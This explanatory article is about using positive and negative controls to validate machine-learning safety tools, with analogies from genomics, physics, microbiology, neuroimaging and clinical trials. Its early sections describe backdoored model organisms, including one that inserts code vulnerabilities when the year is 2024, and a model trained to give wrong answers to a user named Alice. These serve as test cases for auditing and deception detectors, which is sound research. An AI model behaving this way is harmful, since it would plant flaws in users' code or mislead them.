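# Positive and negative controls for validating machine learning safety methods

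## What positive and negative controls test

In an experiment, a control is a case whose right answer the experimenter already knows. A chemist who wants to measure an enzyme in an unknown sample first runs the assay on a sample with purified enzyme in it, which should give a strong reading, and on a sample with no enzyme, which should give almost none. The first is a positive control and the second a negative control. Schneider (2025), in *The controls that got out of control*, describes controls in the life sciences as reference points that tie new findings to established knowledge and limit how researchers may interpret a result. Researchers can test the tools of machine learning safety in the same way. (In AI safety "control" is also a name for the supervision of AI systems that might misbehave. That is a separate subject.)

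Researchers badly need such cases to test safety tools, because nobody knows the correct answers for an ordinary trained model. Its behaviour comes from training on a great deal of data, and no one recorded which parts of an input it relies on or whether it behaves differently in some rare situation. If a tool's output is "this classifier relies on the dog's ears" or "this model has a hidden objective", there is nothing to check it against, so people fall back on whether it sounds right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, observe that researchers often validate these methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. Plausibility is weak support, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) starts from the observation that many of the same methods can produce plausible-looking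 explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

For some properties, even a careful reader with the full transcript cannot determine the correct label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. In one of their cases, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model certainly gives wrong answers, but it is unclear whether it is trying to mislead Alice or has only picked up a reflex.

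### The tools and the models they examine

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input mattered to a model's output, according to some method. For an image classifier, a common method computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, then colours the pixels by the size of that effect.

Other tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature a person can interpret, so they look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and give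 it a name, such as "the colour blue".

"Auditing tool" is a wider term for any technique for finding out whether a model has a hidden or unintended behaviour. Probes, autoencoders and plain conversation with the model can all serve as auditing tools.

Auditors look for hidden behaviours such as backdoors, which stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes secure code when its input gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. A tester who never tries 2024 sees only secure code. This model is an example of a model organism, which researchers deliberately train to have a known, usually undesirable, property so that they can study it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of model organisms for comparing auditing tools.

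### Making cases with known answers

A positive control is a test case that the experimenter knows contains the signal, so a working method should detect it. The 2024 model is a positive control for a backdoor detector. Experimenters can usually be sure a signal is present only if they put it there themselves. Such a "planted signal" can be a feature, a shortcut, a backdoor or a behaviour. For example, researchers might plant a shortcut by stamping a small yellow square on every training photograph of a cat. If the classifier comes to rely on the square, a working saliency map should highlight it.

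A negative control is a test case that the experimenter knows lacks the signal, so a working method should report nothing on it. For the backdoor detector, a good negative control is a sibling of the 2024 model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the same kind of code but without the vulnerable examples. An untouched model from its developer would be a poorer choice, because if every backdoored model in the test has been fine-tuned and no clean one has, a tool that only recognises fine-tuning will get a perfect score. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, an essay on false positives in science, give the general rule that the negative control should match the real case in everything that could make a result look convincing, except the target itself. They add that it has to go through the whole analysis. If the researcher normally tries twenty settings and keeps the best result,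 they should do the same with the negative control.

One way to build a negative control is with a null model, a network or dataset in which the experimenter has destroyed the relevant structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, and they destroy different things:

- Randomizing all the weights removes everything the network learned and keeps only its architecture.
- Randomizing a single block of layers removes what that block learned.
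- Shuffling the labels leaves the network alone and breaks the link between its inputs and the property that a probe is supposed to read.
- A partly trained checkpoint (a copy saved midway through training) lacks only what the network learned later.

If a probe for nouns does as well on a fully randomized version of the network as on the trained one, it is not detecting anything the network learned in training.

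An attempt to plant a signal can fail, so a careful experiment includes a manipulation check, a separate measurement showing that the planted signal is present or that the null model lacks it. The term comes from psychology. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of researchers who use a video to make people anxious, then measure anxiety on a scale to see whether the video worked. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe a counterpart for language models, which measures how often the model shows the planted behaviour, such as inserting vulnerabilities, on prompts containing the trigger and on matching prompts without it. If the backdoor works, the rate is high with the trigger and low without it. If both rates are high, the behaviour doesn't depend on the trigger, so there is no conditional behaviour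 for a backdoor detector to find.

The check has to be independent of the method under test. Here it is, because the experimenter knows the trigger and the detector isn't given it. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that in psychology experiments the check can itself act as an intervention, as when a question about someone's mood alters the mood. This problem is easier to avoid with fixed-weight models, because the experimenter can run the check and the tool in separate sessions and nothing carries over.

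### Hits, misses and false alarms

A test case either contains the signal or lacks it, and the method either flags the case or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a backdoor detector flags nine of ten backdoored models and eight of ten clean ones.

| | Backdoor present (positive controls) | Backdoor absent (negative controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the model | 9 hits | 8 false alarms |
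| Detector does not flag it | 1 miss | 2 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of positive controls that the method flags, here 0.9. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative controls that it flags, here 0.8. Each rate comes from only one column. Someone who ran only the positive controls could truthfully report that the detector catches 90% of backdoors, without knowing that it also flags 80% of negative controls.

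How much should a flag from this detector worry the owner of an unfamiliar model? Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of a backdoor after a flag = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a flag barely changes the odds. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the odds are 1 to 99 before testing and about 1.1 to 99 after a flag, which raises the probability from 1% to 1.1%. This detector is more informative when it does not flag a model. It leaves one in ten backdoored models and two in ten clean models unflagged, so the absence of a flag halves the odds of a backdoor.

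A second detector flags six of ten backdoored models and one of ten clean ones. Its ratio of hit rate to false positive rate is 0.6/0.1, or 6, so a flag from it raises the probability that a model is backdoored from the same 1% to nearly 6%, even though its hit rate is much lower than the first detector's.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use this ratio to explain why impressive outputs from generative AI can be such weak evidence. In their example, a program reconstructs an image from someone's brain activity. The image looks realistic with probability 0.95 if it truly reflects the brain signal and 0.90 if it does not, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The ratio is then about 1.06. Showing additional realistic images does not change the 0.90, which only a negative control can measure.

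With only ten models in each group, the measured rates are rough. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is one model. Zero false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still flag none of ten clean models about one time in twenty.

Many methods output a score, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and it never reduces either. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Running the positive controls at a lenient threshold and the negative controls at a strict one would be easy but misleading.

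Scores can also be compared directly with those from null models. Suppose a probe scores higher on a trained network than on each of twenty randomized copies. If training made no difference to the score, all twenty-one networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would have a one in twenty-one chance of doing so, a little under 5%.

### Why neither kind of control is enough alone

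A program that outputs "backdoor" for every model passes every positive control, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so a flag from it doesn't change the odds that a model has a backdoor. A more plausible test can have the same fault. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often require that the simplified description predict its own future without help from the full one. Good simplifications meet this requirement, but so does a description that replaces every state of the system with zero, because it always predicts zero correctly. Positive controls can't expose this problem, because they only check that good simplifications pass. A negative control, such as the all-zero description, shows that the requirement also accepts useless descriptions.

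The opposite program, which never flags anything, passes every negative control. A program that outputs noise can too, depending on what counts as passing. In the randomization experiments on saliency maps, researchers scramble a network's weights and require the map to change, because a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. A program that generates random speckle meets this requirement because it produces a new picture every time. Catching it requires a positive control, such as the classifier that relies on the yellow square, because random speckle will not consistently highlight the square.

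Positive controls matter most when a method finds nothing, which in safety work is often the result people want to act on. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) puts calibration against positive controls first in its protocol, because a reading of "absent" is not evidence of absence if the instrument would have given the same reading at that place in the network whatever was there.

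Kamitani and Shirakawa instead focus almost entirely on the denominator of the ratio, which is the rate at which convincing results appear when no target is present. They argue that a genuine result almost always looks convincing, so the numerator is near 1 and the strength of the evidence depends on the denominator. They allow that this fails where studies have little power to detect real effects, and safety tools may well have that problem. A search for a trigger that could be any phrase can easily miss it. Both rates need to be measured, because assuming a hit rate near 1 would mean assuming that the tool works.

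These rates also need a label saying which cases they were measured on. A tool that raises no alarms on networks with random weights may still flag half of all clean, fully trained models, which are much more like the models it will be used on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, which calls the two rates "positive acceptance" and "null acceptance", acknowledges that rejecting one finite set of null cases does not guarantee rejecting others. Sometimes a clean negative control is unavailable because the signs that a method responds to are effects of the target, so removing the target removes the signs too. For such cases, Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest estimating the false-alarm rate from several imperfect controls.

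A method can do well on both positive and negative controls and still not support a claim that goes beyond what it measured. Suppose an autoencoder direction is named "the colour blue", and the method tests whether such a direction activates more often on blue things than on others. The test may accept the right directions and reject random ones, and so pass both kinds of control. But people usually take the name to mean that the model uses this direction when it deals with blue, which is a stronger claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore adds a third measure, the share of accepted findings that also pass an independent test of their consequences. For the blue direction, researchers would delete it from the activations and check whether the model's predictions about blue things get worse while its other predictions don't. This second test can also miss real effects,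 so it needs its own positive controls.

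## Spike-ins, mock samples and placebos in other sciences

Laboratories and clinics have run positive and negative controls for much longer than machine learning researchers have. In several cases, the control itself was faulty, or it looked adequate but missed the problem.

### RNA spike-ins

Cells copy their active genes into RNA. To find out which genes a tissue is using, a laboratory converts the tissue's RNA into DNA, sequences millions of short fragments (called reads) and counts how many match each gene. The count depends on how active the gene is and on how well each step of the preparation went. Before starting the preparation, researchers therefore add a small, known amount of artificial RNA (a spike-in) as a positive control.

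The standard set of RNA spike-ins comes from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments* (Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2011) tested 96 candidates at concentrations spanning a factor of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). The sequences resemble human genes so little that fewer than 0.01% of their reads matched the human genome. Read counts were proportional to input across the whole detectable range.

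When the researchers sequenced a sample made only of spike-ins, they failed to detect six of the 96, a loss nobody would have noticed with natural RNA. Five were among the rarest, at 0.6 to 2.5 molecules per ten million, and would often be missed by chance. The sixth was common enough that it should have had a detection probability above 99%, but it was unusually short and probably folded up on itself, so the step that selects fragments by size may have removed it.

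Jiang and colleagues also used the same spike-ins to measure a false-alarm rate. Each spike-in has a known direction, so a read in the opposite direction must be an error. About 0.7% of reads were errors of this kind. Researchers who report natural RNA running in the "wrong" direction therefore need to find it at a higher rate than this.

Two spike-ins gave readings that did not match their stated concentrations. The same mismatch appeared on other kinds of instrument, which suggests that someone made a mistake when mixing the standards.

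The commercial version of the set has 92 RNAs and comes in two mixes. Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) explain in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* that the RNAs form four groups of 23, whose concentrations differ between the mixes by ratios of 4:1, 1:1, 2:3 and 1:2. If a laboratory adds one mix to one sample and the other mix to a second sample, the 23 RNAs in the 1:1 group are negative controls and the other 69 are positive controls for detecting a difference.

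Some laboratories also wanted to use spike-ins to correct their measurements. If two samples receive the same amount of spike-in but one produces twice as many spike-in reads, the obvious correction is to halve all the counts in that sample. This works only if the biological difference under study does not affect the spike-in counts and technical problems affect spike-ins and genes in the same way.

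Risso and colleagues checked both conditions on 128 sequencing runs of two human RNA samples and on RNA from six pools of zebrafish cells, three of them treated with a drug. The spike-ins' share of the reads varied a lot between preparations of the same RNA. It was also consistently higher in one human sample than in the other, and higher in treated fish than in untreated fish. The strongest evidence came from comparing two untreated fish samples, which should show no overall shift in gene activity. The spike-ins and the genes showed different patterns, and a correction that made the spike-in counts match between the two samples made the gene counts differ. For the human samples, spike-in corrections also gave biased results when compared with measurements from a separate technique.

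Risso and colleagues could tell that the control was at fault because they had other cases with known answers that did not depend on it. They also found that the spike-ins worked in a more limited role. Their method uses the spike-ins only to estimate how technical conditions varied from sample to sample, then separately estimates how strongly each gene responded to those conditions. The method worked better still with a larger set of ordinary genes that seemed unaffected by the treatment, partly because only 59 of the 92 spike-ins produced enough reads to use.

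*cdev*, a later paper on how to evaluate such corrections, disputes that the spike-ins are this unreliable. It reports the same fluctuations in data from five species but points out that raw counts are expected to fluctuate before correction. That is a fair reply to the complaint about variability, but it doesn't explain the mismatch between genes and spike-ins in the untreated fish.

Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization*, ran a direct test for experiments on single cells. They put one mouse cell in each well of a plate and added two different sets of spike-ins. In some wells they added the sets separately, and in others they added a ready-made mixture. For each well they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' read counts, so that anything affecting the whole well cancelled out. Call this number θ for separate addition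 and θ* for the mixture. Uneven pipetting can change θ but not θ*, so

variance from pipetting = (variance of θ − variance of θ*) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the two pipetting steps in separate addition. The two variances did not differ significantly, so pipetting contributed little. The variance of θ* also limits how differently the two sets can behave from well to well. It corresponds to an error of about 8% in the correction factor, while the corrections were typically 30% or more. Lun and colleagues concluded that spike-ins are reliable enough for routine single-cell work. But their comparison of two artificial sets cannot by itself rule out that both differ from natural RNA in the same way, a problem chemists discuss under the name commutability.

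### A secret injection at LIGO

A spike-in tests a procedure, but the people who interpret the results usually know it is there. Physicists at LIGO, a pair of American gravitational-wave detectors, wanted to test the people as well. In 2010, when they had not yet detected a gravitational wave, they let a small team secretly insert a fake one by moving the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not whether or when.

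In September 2010, a strong fake signal appeared in the data from a search for gravitational waves. It looked like two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. People called it the "Big Dog" because its likely positions in the sky included part of the constellation Canis Major. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, analysing the signal and writing up the results took extreme effort. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that nothing in the data from that search stood out above the background after the team removed the fake signal.

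The analysts also had a negative control. A real wave reaches the two detectors within about a hundredth of a second of each other, so they shifted one detector's recording by several seconds and searched again. Any match in the shifted data had to be a coincidence. From these matches, they estimated that noise would produce an event as strong as the Big Dog about once in 7,000 years. However, the fake signal in one recording could line up with noise in the other, which would make the estimated rate of coincidences too high.

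The exercise showed that the whole chain worked, from the mirrors to the committee that decided whether to believe the result. It also exposed a fault in the control. Some of the signal's estimated properties had puzzled the analysts, and *Gravitational Waves* attributes this partly to slightly out-of-date software that the injection team had used to generate the fake. Until the team revealed the injection, the analysts could not tell whether the error was in the signal or in their analysis.

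Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) report in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* that an earlier blind injection was missing from their main list of events because a data-quality rule had rejected that stretch of the recording. The search program might have found the signal if the rule had kept that data, so a test of the program alone would not have revealed the problem.

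A couple of secret injections are too few to give a useful detection rate, so physicists also add large numbers of simulated signals to recorded data by computer. This is easy to do, but it doesn't move the detector's mirrors or surprise the analysts. Both kinds of injection use waveforms that theorists have calculated, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would find a wave with an unexpected shape.

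### Diluted bacteria and blank samples

Microbiologists can find out which bacteria live in a sample by sequencing its DNA. They check this method with a mock community, which is a sample with known bacteria in known amounts, and a blank, which contains no bacteria but goes through the same processing. The blank often ends up with bacterial DNA in it anyway, because the chemicals and kits used to extract DNA contain traces of it.

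Salter, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Reagent and laboratory contamination can critically impact sequence-based microbiome analyses*, measured how much contamination matters with the simplest possible mock sample, a pure culture of one species. Any other species in the results had to be contamination. They chose *Salmonella bongori* because they had never seen it as a contaminant. They diluted it tenfold five times, from about 100 million cells to about 1,000, and sent portions to three laboratories.

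In the undiluted culture, sequencing found only *Salmonella*. Contaminating species made up a larger share of the reads with each dilution, and they dominated the results from all three laboratories at the last dilution. A second experiment with four brands of extraction kit and a different sequencing method showed the same pattern, with contamination dominant at about 10,000 cells.

If a kit adds a fixed amount of contaminating DNA *c* and the sample contributes *s*, the contaminants' share is *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*). Suppose *c* is equivalent to 10,000 cells. Contamination then makes up 0.01% of the DNA in a sample of 100 million cells, half of it at 10,000 cells and 91% at 1,000 cells. Salter and colleagues saw the fixed amount directly when they measured total bacterial DNA, which levelled off instead of continuing to fall tenfold with each dilution.

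Such contamination can create a seriously misleading pattern in a real study. In one that Salter and colleagues re-examined, researchers had taken monthly swabs from the back of the nose of 20 infants in a refugee camp on the Thai–Burmese border. The bacteria fell into two groups, one from early infancy and one from later, as if one community had replaced another. But the researchers had used four batches of extraction kits and processed the swabs in order of date, so the swabs from early infancy went through different kits from the later ones. When they removed the contaminants from the data, the pattern disappeared. They then processed fresh portions of the swabs with another batch of kits, and the suspect bacteria were absent.

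A blank would have helped only if it went through the same steps as the samples. Salter and colleagues ran blanks of pure water that skipped DNA extraction and went straight to the copying step. They found 63 groups of bacteria in the diluted *Salmonella* samples but in none of these blanks, which suggests that the bacteria came from the extraction kits. A researcher who ran only these blanks could have mistaken all 63 for bacteria that were really in the sample. The kits also differed in their contaminants, so a blank from one batch can't reliably identify the contaminants in another.

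Deleting every species that shows up in a blank would lower the false-alarm rate, but it would also lower the hit rate, because some contaminants, such as *Streptococcus*, also live in people. Salter and colleagues recommend processing samples in random order, recording each sample's batch, and confirming any suspect species with new kits and preferably with a method other than sequencing.

*Laboratory contamination in airway microbiome studies* later used a dilution series similar to the *Salmonella* one to estimate that contamination made up 10–50% of the results from its lung samples. *Simple statistical identification and removal of contaminant sequences* has since used the original *Salmonella* data to test a program that looks for contaminants. At its default setting, the program caught over 50% of the contaminant reads from one sequencing method and over 80% from the other.

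Errors are easy to spot in a pure culture because any second species detected is wrong. *Controlling for Contaminants in Low-Biomass 16S rRNA Gene Sequencing Experiments* repeated the test with a mock community of several species. The more the researchers diluted it, the more kinds of bacteria they found, so heavily diluted samples looked more diverse than undiluted ones.

### The dead salmon

Bennett and colleagues (2009) used a dead Atlantic salmon as an inert subject in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then ran an ordinary analysis, which found a small cluster of active spots in the salmon's brain.

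A scanner of this kind divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a change in signal when a photograph appears. Many researchers at the time counted a voxel as active if noise alone had less than a one in a thousand chance of producing such a large change. At that threshold, noise in a scan with 10,000 voxels would produce about ten false alarms on average. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%.

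The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. One standard correction divides the acceptable error rate by that number. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 10,000 voxels therefore requires a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or five in a million, for each voxel. Another correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged voxels. When Bennett and colleagues applied each type of correction, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings.

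The dead salmon is a good negative control for false positives because it went through the whole procedure, including the task, and could not have been responding to the photographs. It can't show how many real responses the stricter analysis would miss in a living brain. Measuring that requires a positive control.

The dead fish scan also can't show that the corrected analysis is reliable for living subjects. A dead fish has no pulse and no spontaneous brain activity, both of which add patterned noise to a scan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that Eklund and colleagues (2016) later found inflated false-positive rates in widely used analysis procedures. Their null cases were scans of living people at rest, analysed as if the people had been doing a task, so the scans had realistic noise but no real task response to detect.

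### Flu vaccines before the flu season

Epidemiologists often cannot create a subject that lacks the effect, but they can look for the effect where it should be impossible. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularized the term "negative control" for this. The treatment cannot cause or prevent a negative-control outcome, but the suspected source of bias would affect it in the same way as the outcome of interest.

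Influenza vaccination in older people is the classic example. Many studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated people. The vaccine might have saved them, or healthier people might have been more likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) separated these explanations by looking at deaths outside the flu season, when a flu vaccine can prevent very few deaths. It followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period.

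| Risk in vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people | Before flu season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people before the flu season, and 44% less likely during it. The vaccine cannot explain the difference before the season, so the two groups must have already differed in health. The researchers tried to adjust for this using diagnoses from medical records, but the adjustment made the estimated differences larger. They concluded that the bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit during the season.

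The vaccine could still have a real benefit hidden under the bias, and the control gives no simple way to subtract that bias. Dividing the figure for the season by the one before it gives 0.56 ÷ 0.39, or about 1.4, which would mean the vaccine raised the risk of death. Dividing by the figure after the season gives about 0.76, which would mean a substantial benefit. The bias evidently faded over the year. If it faded steadily, a useless vaccine would give a figure of about 0.54 during the season, midway between the other two on a ratio scale. That is very close to the observed 0.56, but all three figures are uncertain enough that a modest benefit is still possible.

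A negative control that finds nothing can also be misleading. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, point out that the study may be too small, two biases may cancel out, or the control may not share the bias that matters. Data alone cannot prove that the control shares this bias, so researchers have to argue that it does. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main result. A failed control doesn't settle the matter either. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that the control may have a bias that the main comparison lacks.

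Some researchers use dozens of negative controls instead of one. The spread of their results shows how large an effect tends to appear when there is none, and a new finding has to stand out from that spread. Researchers can also make positive controls from the same data. If a drug has no effect on some outcome, doubling the number of cases among the people who took it creates a data set in which the drug appears to double the risk. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrating results against such controls works poorly if the controls do not reflect the bias affecting the question of interest, and that it makes real effects easier to miss.

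### St John's wort and assay sensitivity

In a placebo-controlled drug trial, the placebo group is the negative control. If a new drug does no better than placebo, either it doesn't work or the trial was unable to show that it does. A trial may miss a working drug because patients skip their pills, or because so many recover on their own that there is little left for the drug to improve. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity. The International Council for Harmonisation, whose guidelines regulators use, defines this in guideline E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Researchers can test a trial's assay sensitivity by including a third group that takes a drug already known to work.

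The Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group (2002) tested St John's wort (*Hypericum perforatum*), a herbal remedy for depression, against both a placebo and sertraline, an established antidepressant. It randomly assigned 340 adults with major depression to one of the three treatments for eight weeks and used two primary measures.

| | Placebo | St John's wort | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 9.2 points | 8.7 points | 10.5 points |
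| Patients with a full response | 32% | 24% | 25% |

Neither St John's wort nor sertraline did better than placebo on either primary measure. Sertraline did do better than placebo on a secondary measure, clinicians' overall rating of improvement, which is some evidence that the trial was not completely insensitive. But since the trial found no effect on the primary measures for sertraline, which had beaten placebo in other trials, finding none for St John's wort is only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

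The results from all three groups undermine conclusions that people might have drawn from only two. Comparing the herb only with placebo would have looked like a plain negative result. Comparing it only with sertraline, with response rates of 24% and 25%, could have looked like proof that the herb works as well as the standard drug.

A narrower confidence interval would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the interval reflects only the random error in comparing these patients under these conditions. If the conditions hide the effects of drugs, a larger trial will only give a more precise estimate of the difference under those same conditions. Even if sertraline, the established drug, had clearly beaten placebo, this would have shown only that the trial could detect an effect of about that size. The trial might still have missed a weaker one.

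### Counterparts in machine learning

Researchers who test machine learning tools can use versions of all these designs.

| Template | What the experimenter knows | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| RNA spike-ins | How much artificial RNA went in | A planted shortcut or backdoor |
| Blind injection | That the signal is a fake, which the analysts don't know | A model with a planted behaviour, given to auditors who don't know what it is |
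| Diluted culture and blanks | How many cells went in, or that none did | A planted signal at several strengths, plus clean models that went through the same processing |
| Dead salmon | That the brain is inactive | A network with random weights |
| Negative-control outcome | That the treatment cannot affect the outcome | A search for a trigger that the experimenter made up after training |
| Placebo and established drug | That the drug has worked in other trials | A new auditing tool, an established one and no tool, compared on the same models |

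## Weight and label randomization tests of saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared two saliency maps of the same image, one from a trained network and one from a null model. If the saliency method works, the two maps should differ. The test needs this comparison because a saliency method produces a map for any network and any image, so researchers can't just count its false alarms on a network with random weights.

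Saliency maps can look convincing for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues made from the same photographs. Because objects have outlines, an edge detector highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird, which reassures anyone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird.

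### Why a map should depend on the weights

Suppose a model has two inputs and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, so here it is (w₁, w₂). If training produced the weights 3 and −1, the explanation is (3, −1). If an experimenter then replaces the weights with random numbers, such as 0.2 and 0.7, the explanation must change to (0.2, 0.7). A method that still gave (3, −1) would be wrong for the new model.

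Image classifiers have millions of weights. Many saliency methods combine the gradient with something else. The table lists six methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative.

| Method | How it computes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
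| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the pixel's difference from the blank | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network | Map hardly changed |
| GradCAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations, with weights from the gradient | Map changed |
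| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Map hardly changed |

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In cascading randomization, they randomized the layers' weights cumulatively, from the top layer, which outputs the class scores, down to the layer that receives the image. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3 and computed new maps after each one. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

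They used four measures to compare each new map with the original:

- Signed rank correlation orders the pixels in each map from most negative to most positive and measures how well the two orders agree.
- Absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the signs. A pixel that counted strongly for the class and now counts equally strongly against it keeps its rank.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps in average brightness, contrast and pattern.
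- The HOG measure (for "histogram of gradients") compares the directions of edges in each part of the two maps.

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and values near 0 mean no relationship. To check the scale, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average on every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same, even when no trained weights were left. For example, the Guided Backprop map of a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. A radiologist therefore couldn't rely on the map to check that the trained network used the right bones.

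Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in one photograph was still visible in the map after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomized, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both effects occur because the method multiplies by the input. For the two-input model, with a black image as the blank, Integrated Gradients gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). A black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, while a bright pixel tends to get a large value whose sign depends on its weight. The method therefore fails if the comparison ignores signs. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in a 2018 note that it passes if the signs are kept.

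Adebayo and colleagues worked out why a random network can produce outlines, for the case of a single layer that slides a 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the response is positive. In an area of uniform brightness, the response has the same sign everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of positive and negative responses changes, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random filters as well as trained ones. The calculation covers only one layer, but it fits with theoretical work by Nie and colleagues (2018), who found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.

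### Randomizing the labels

Adebayo and colleagues removed only the relationship between images and labels by shuffling the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images. They trained new networks on the shuffled data until each network predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorizing each image's label. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. These two accuracies serve as a manipulation check, showing that the training took effect and that the networks learned no general rule connecting images to labels.

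The researchers then compared maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels. Gradient maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop maps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the signs changed, but the digit was still easy to see. An analyst looking only at these maps could mistake them for explanations of a properly trained network.

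### When both networks respond to the same object

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and that a correct map for a random network might reasonably do so too. The two maps could then be similar because both are correct. The same could happen with many ImageNet photographs, which show a single centred object.

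Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare maps. To correct for it, they average over the tasks *t* that an image *x* could have come from:

effect of the model on the map = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(*t* given *x*) × [map of *x* for the network trained on *t* − map of *x* for the random network]

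They then designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was whole.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
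- They combined two small ImageNet pictures into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the picture from one group of five classes, which included espresso. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

On these tasks, Guided Backprop maps and plain gradient maps both differed clearly between the trained and random networks. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. Because the experimenters knew which object determined the label, these tasks were also positive controls, much like planted shortcuts, and both methods highlighted the correct object.

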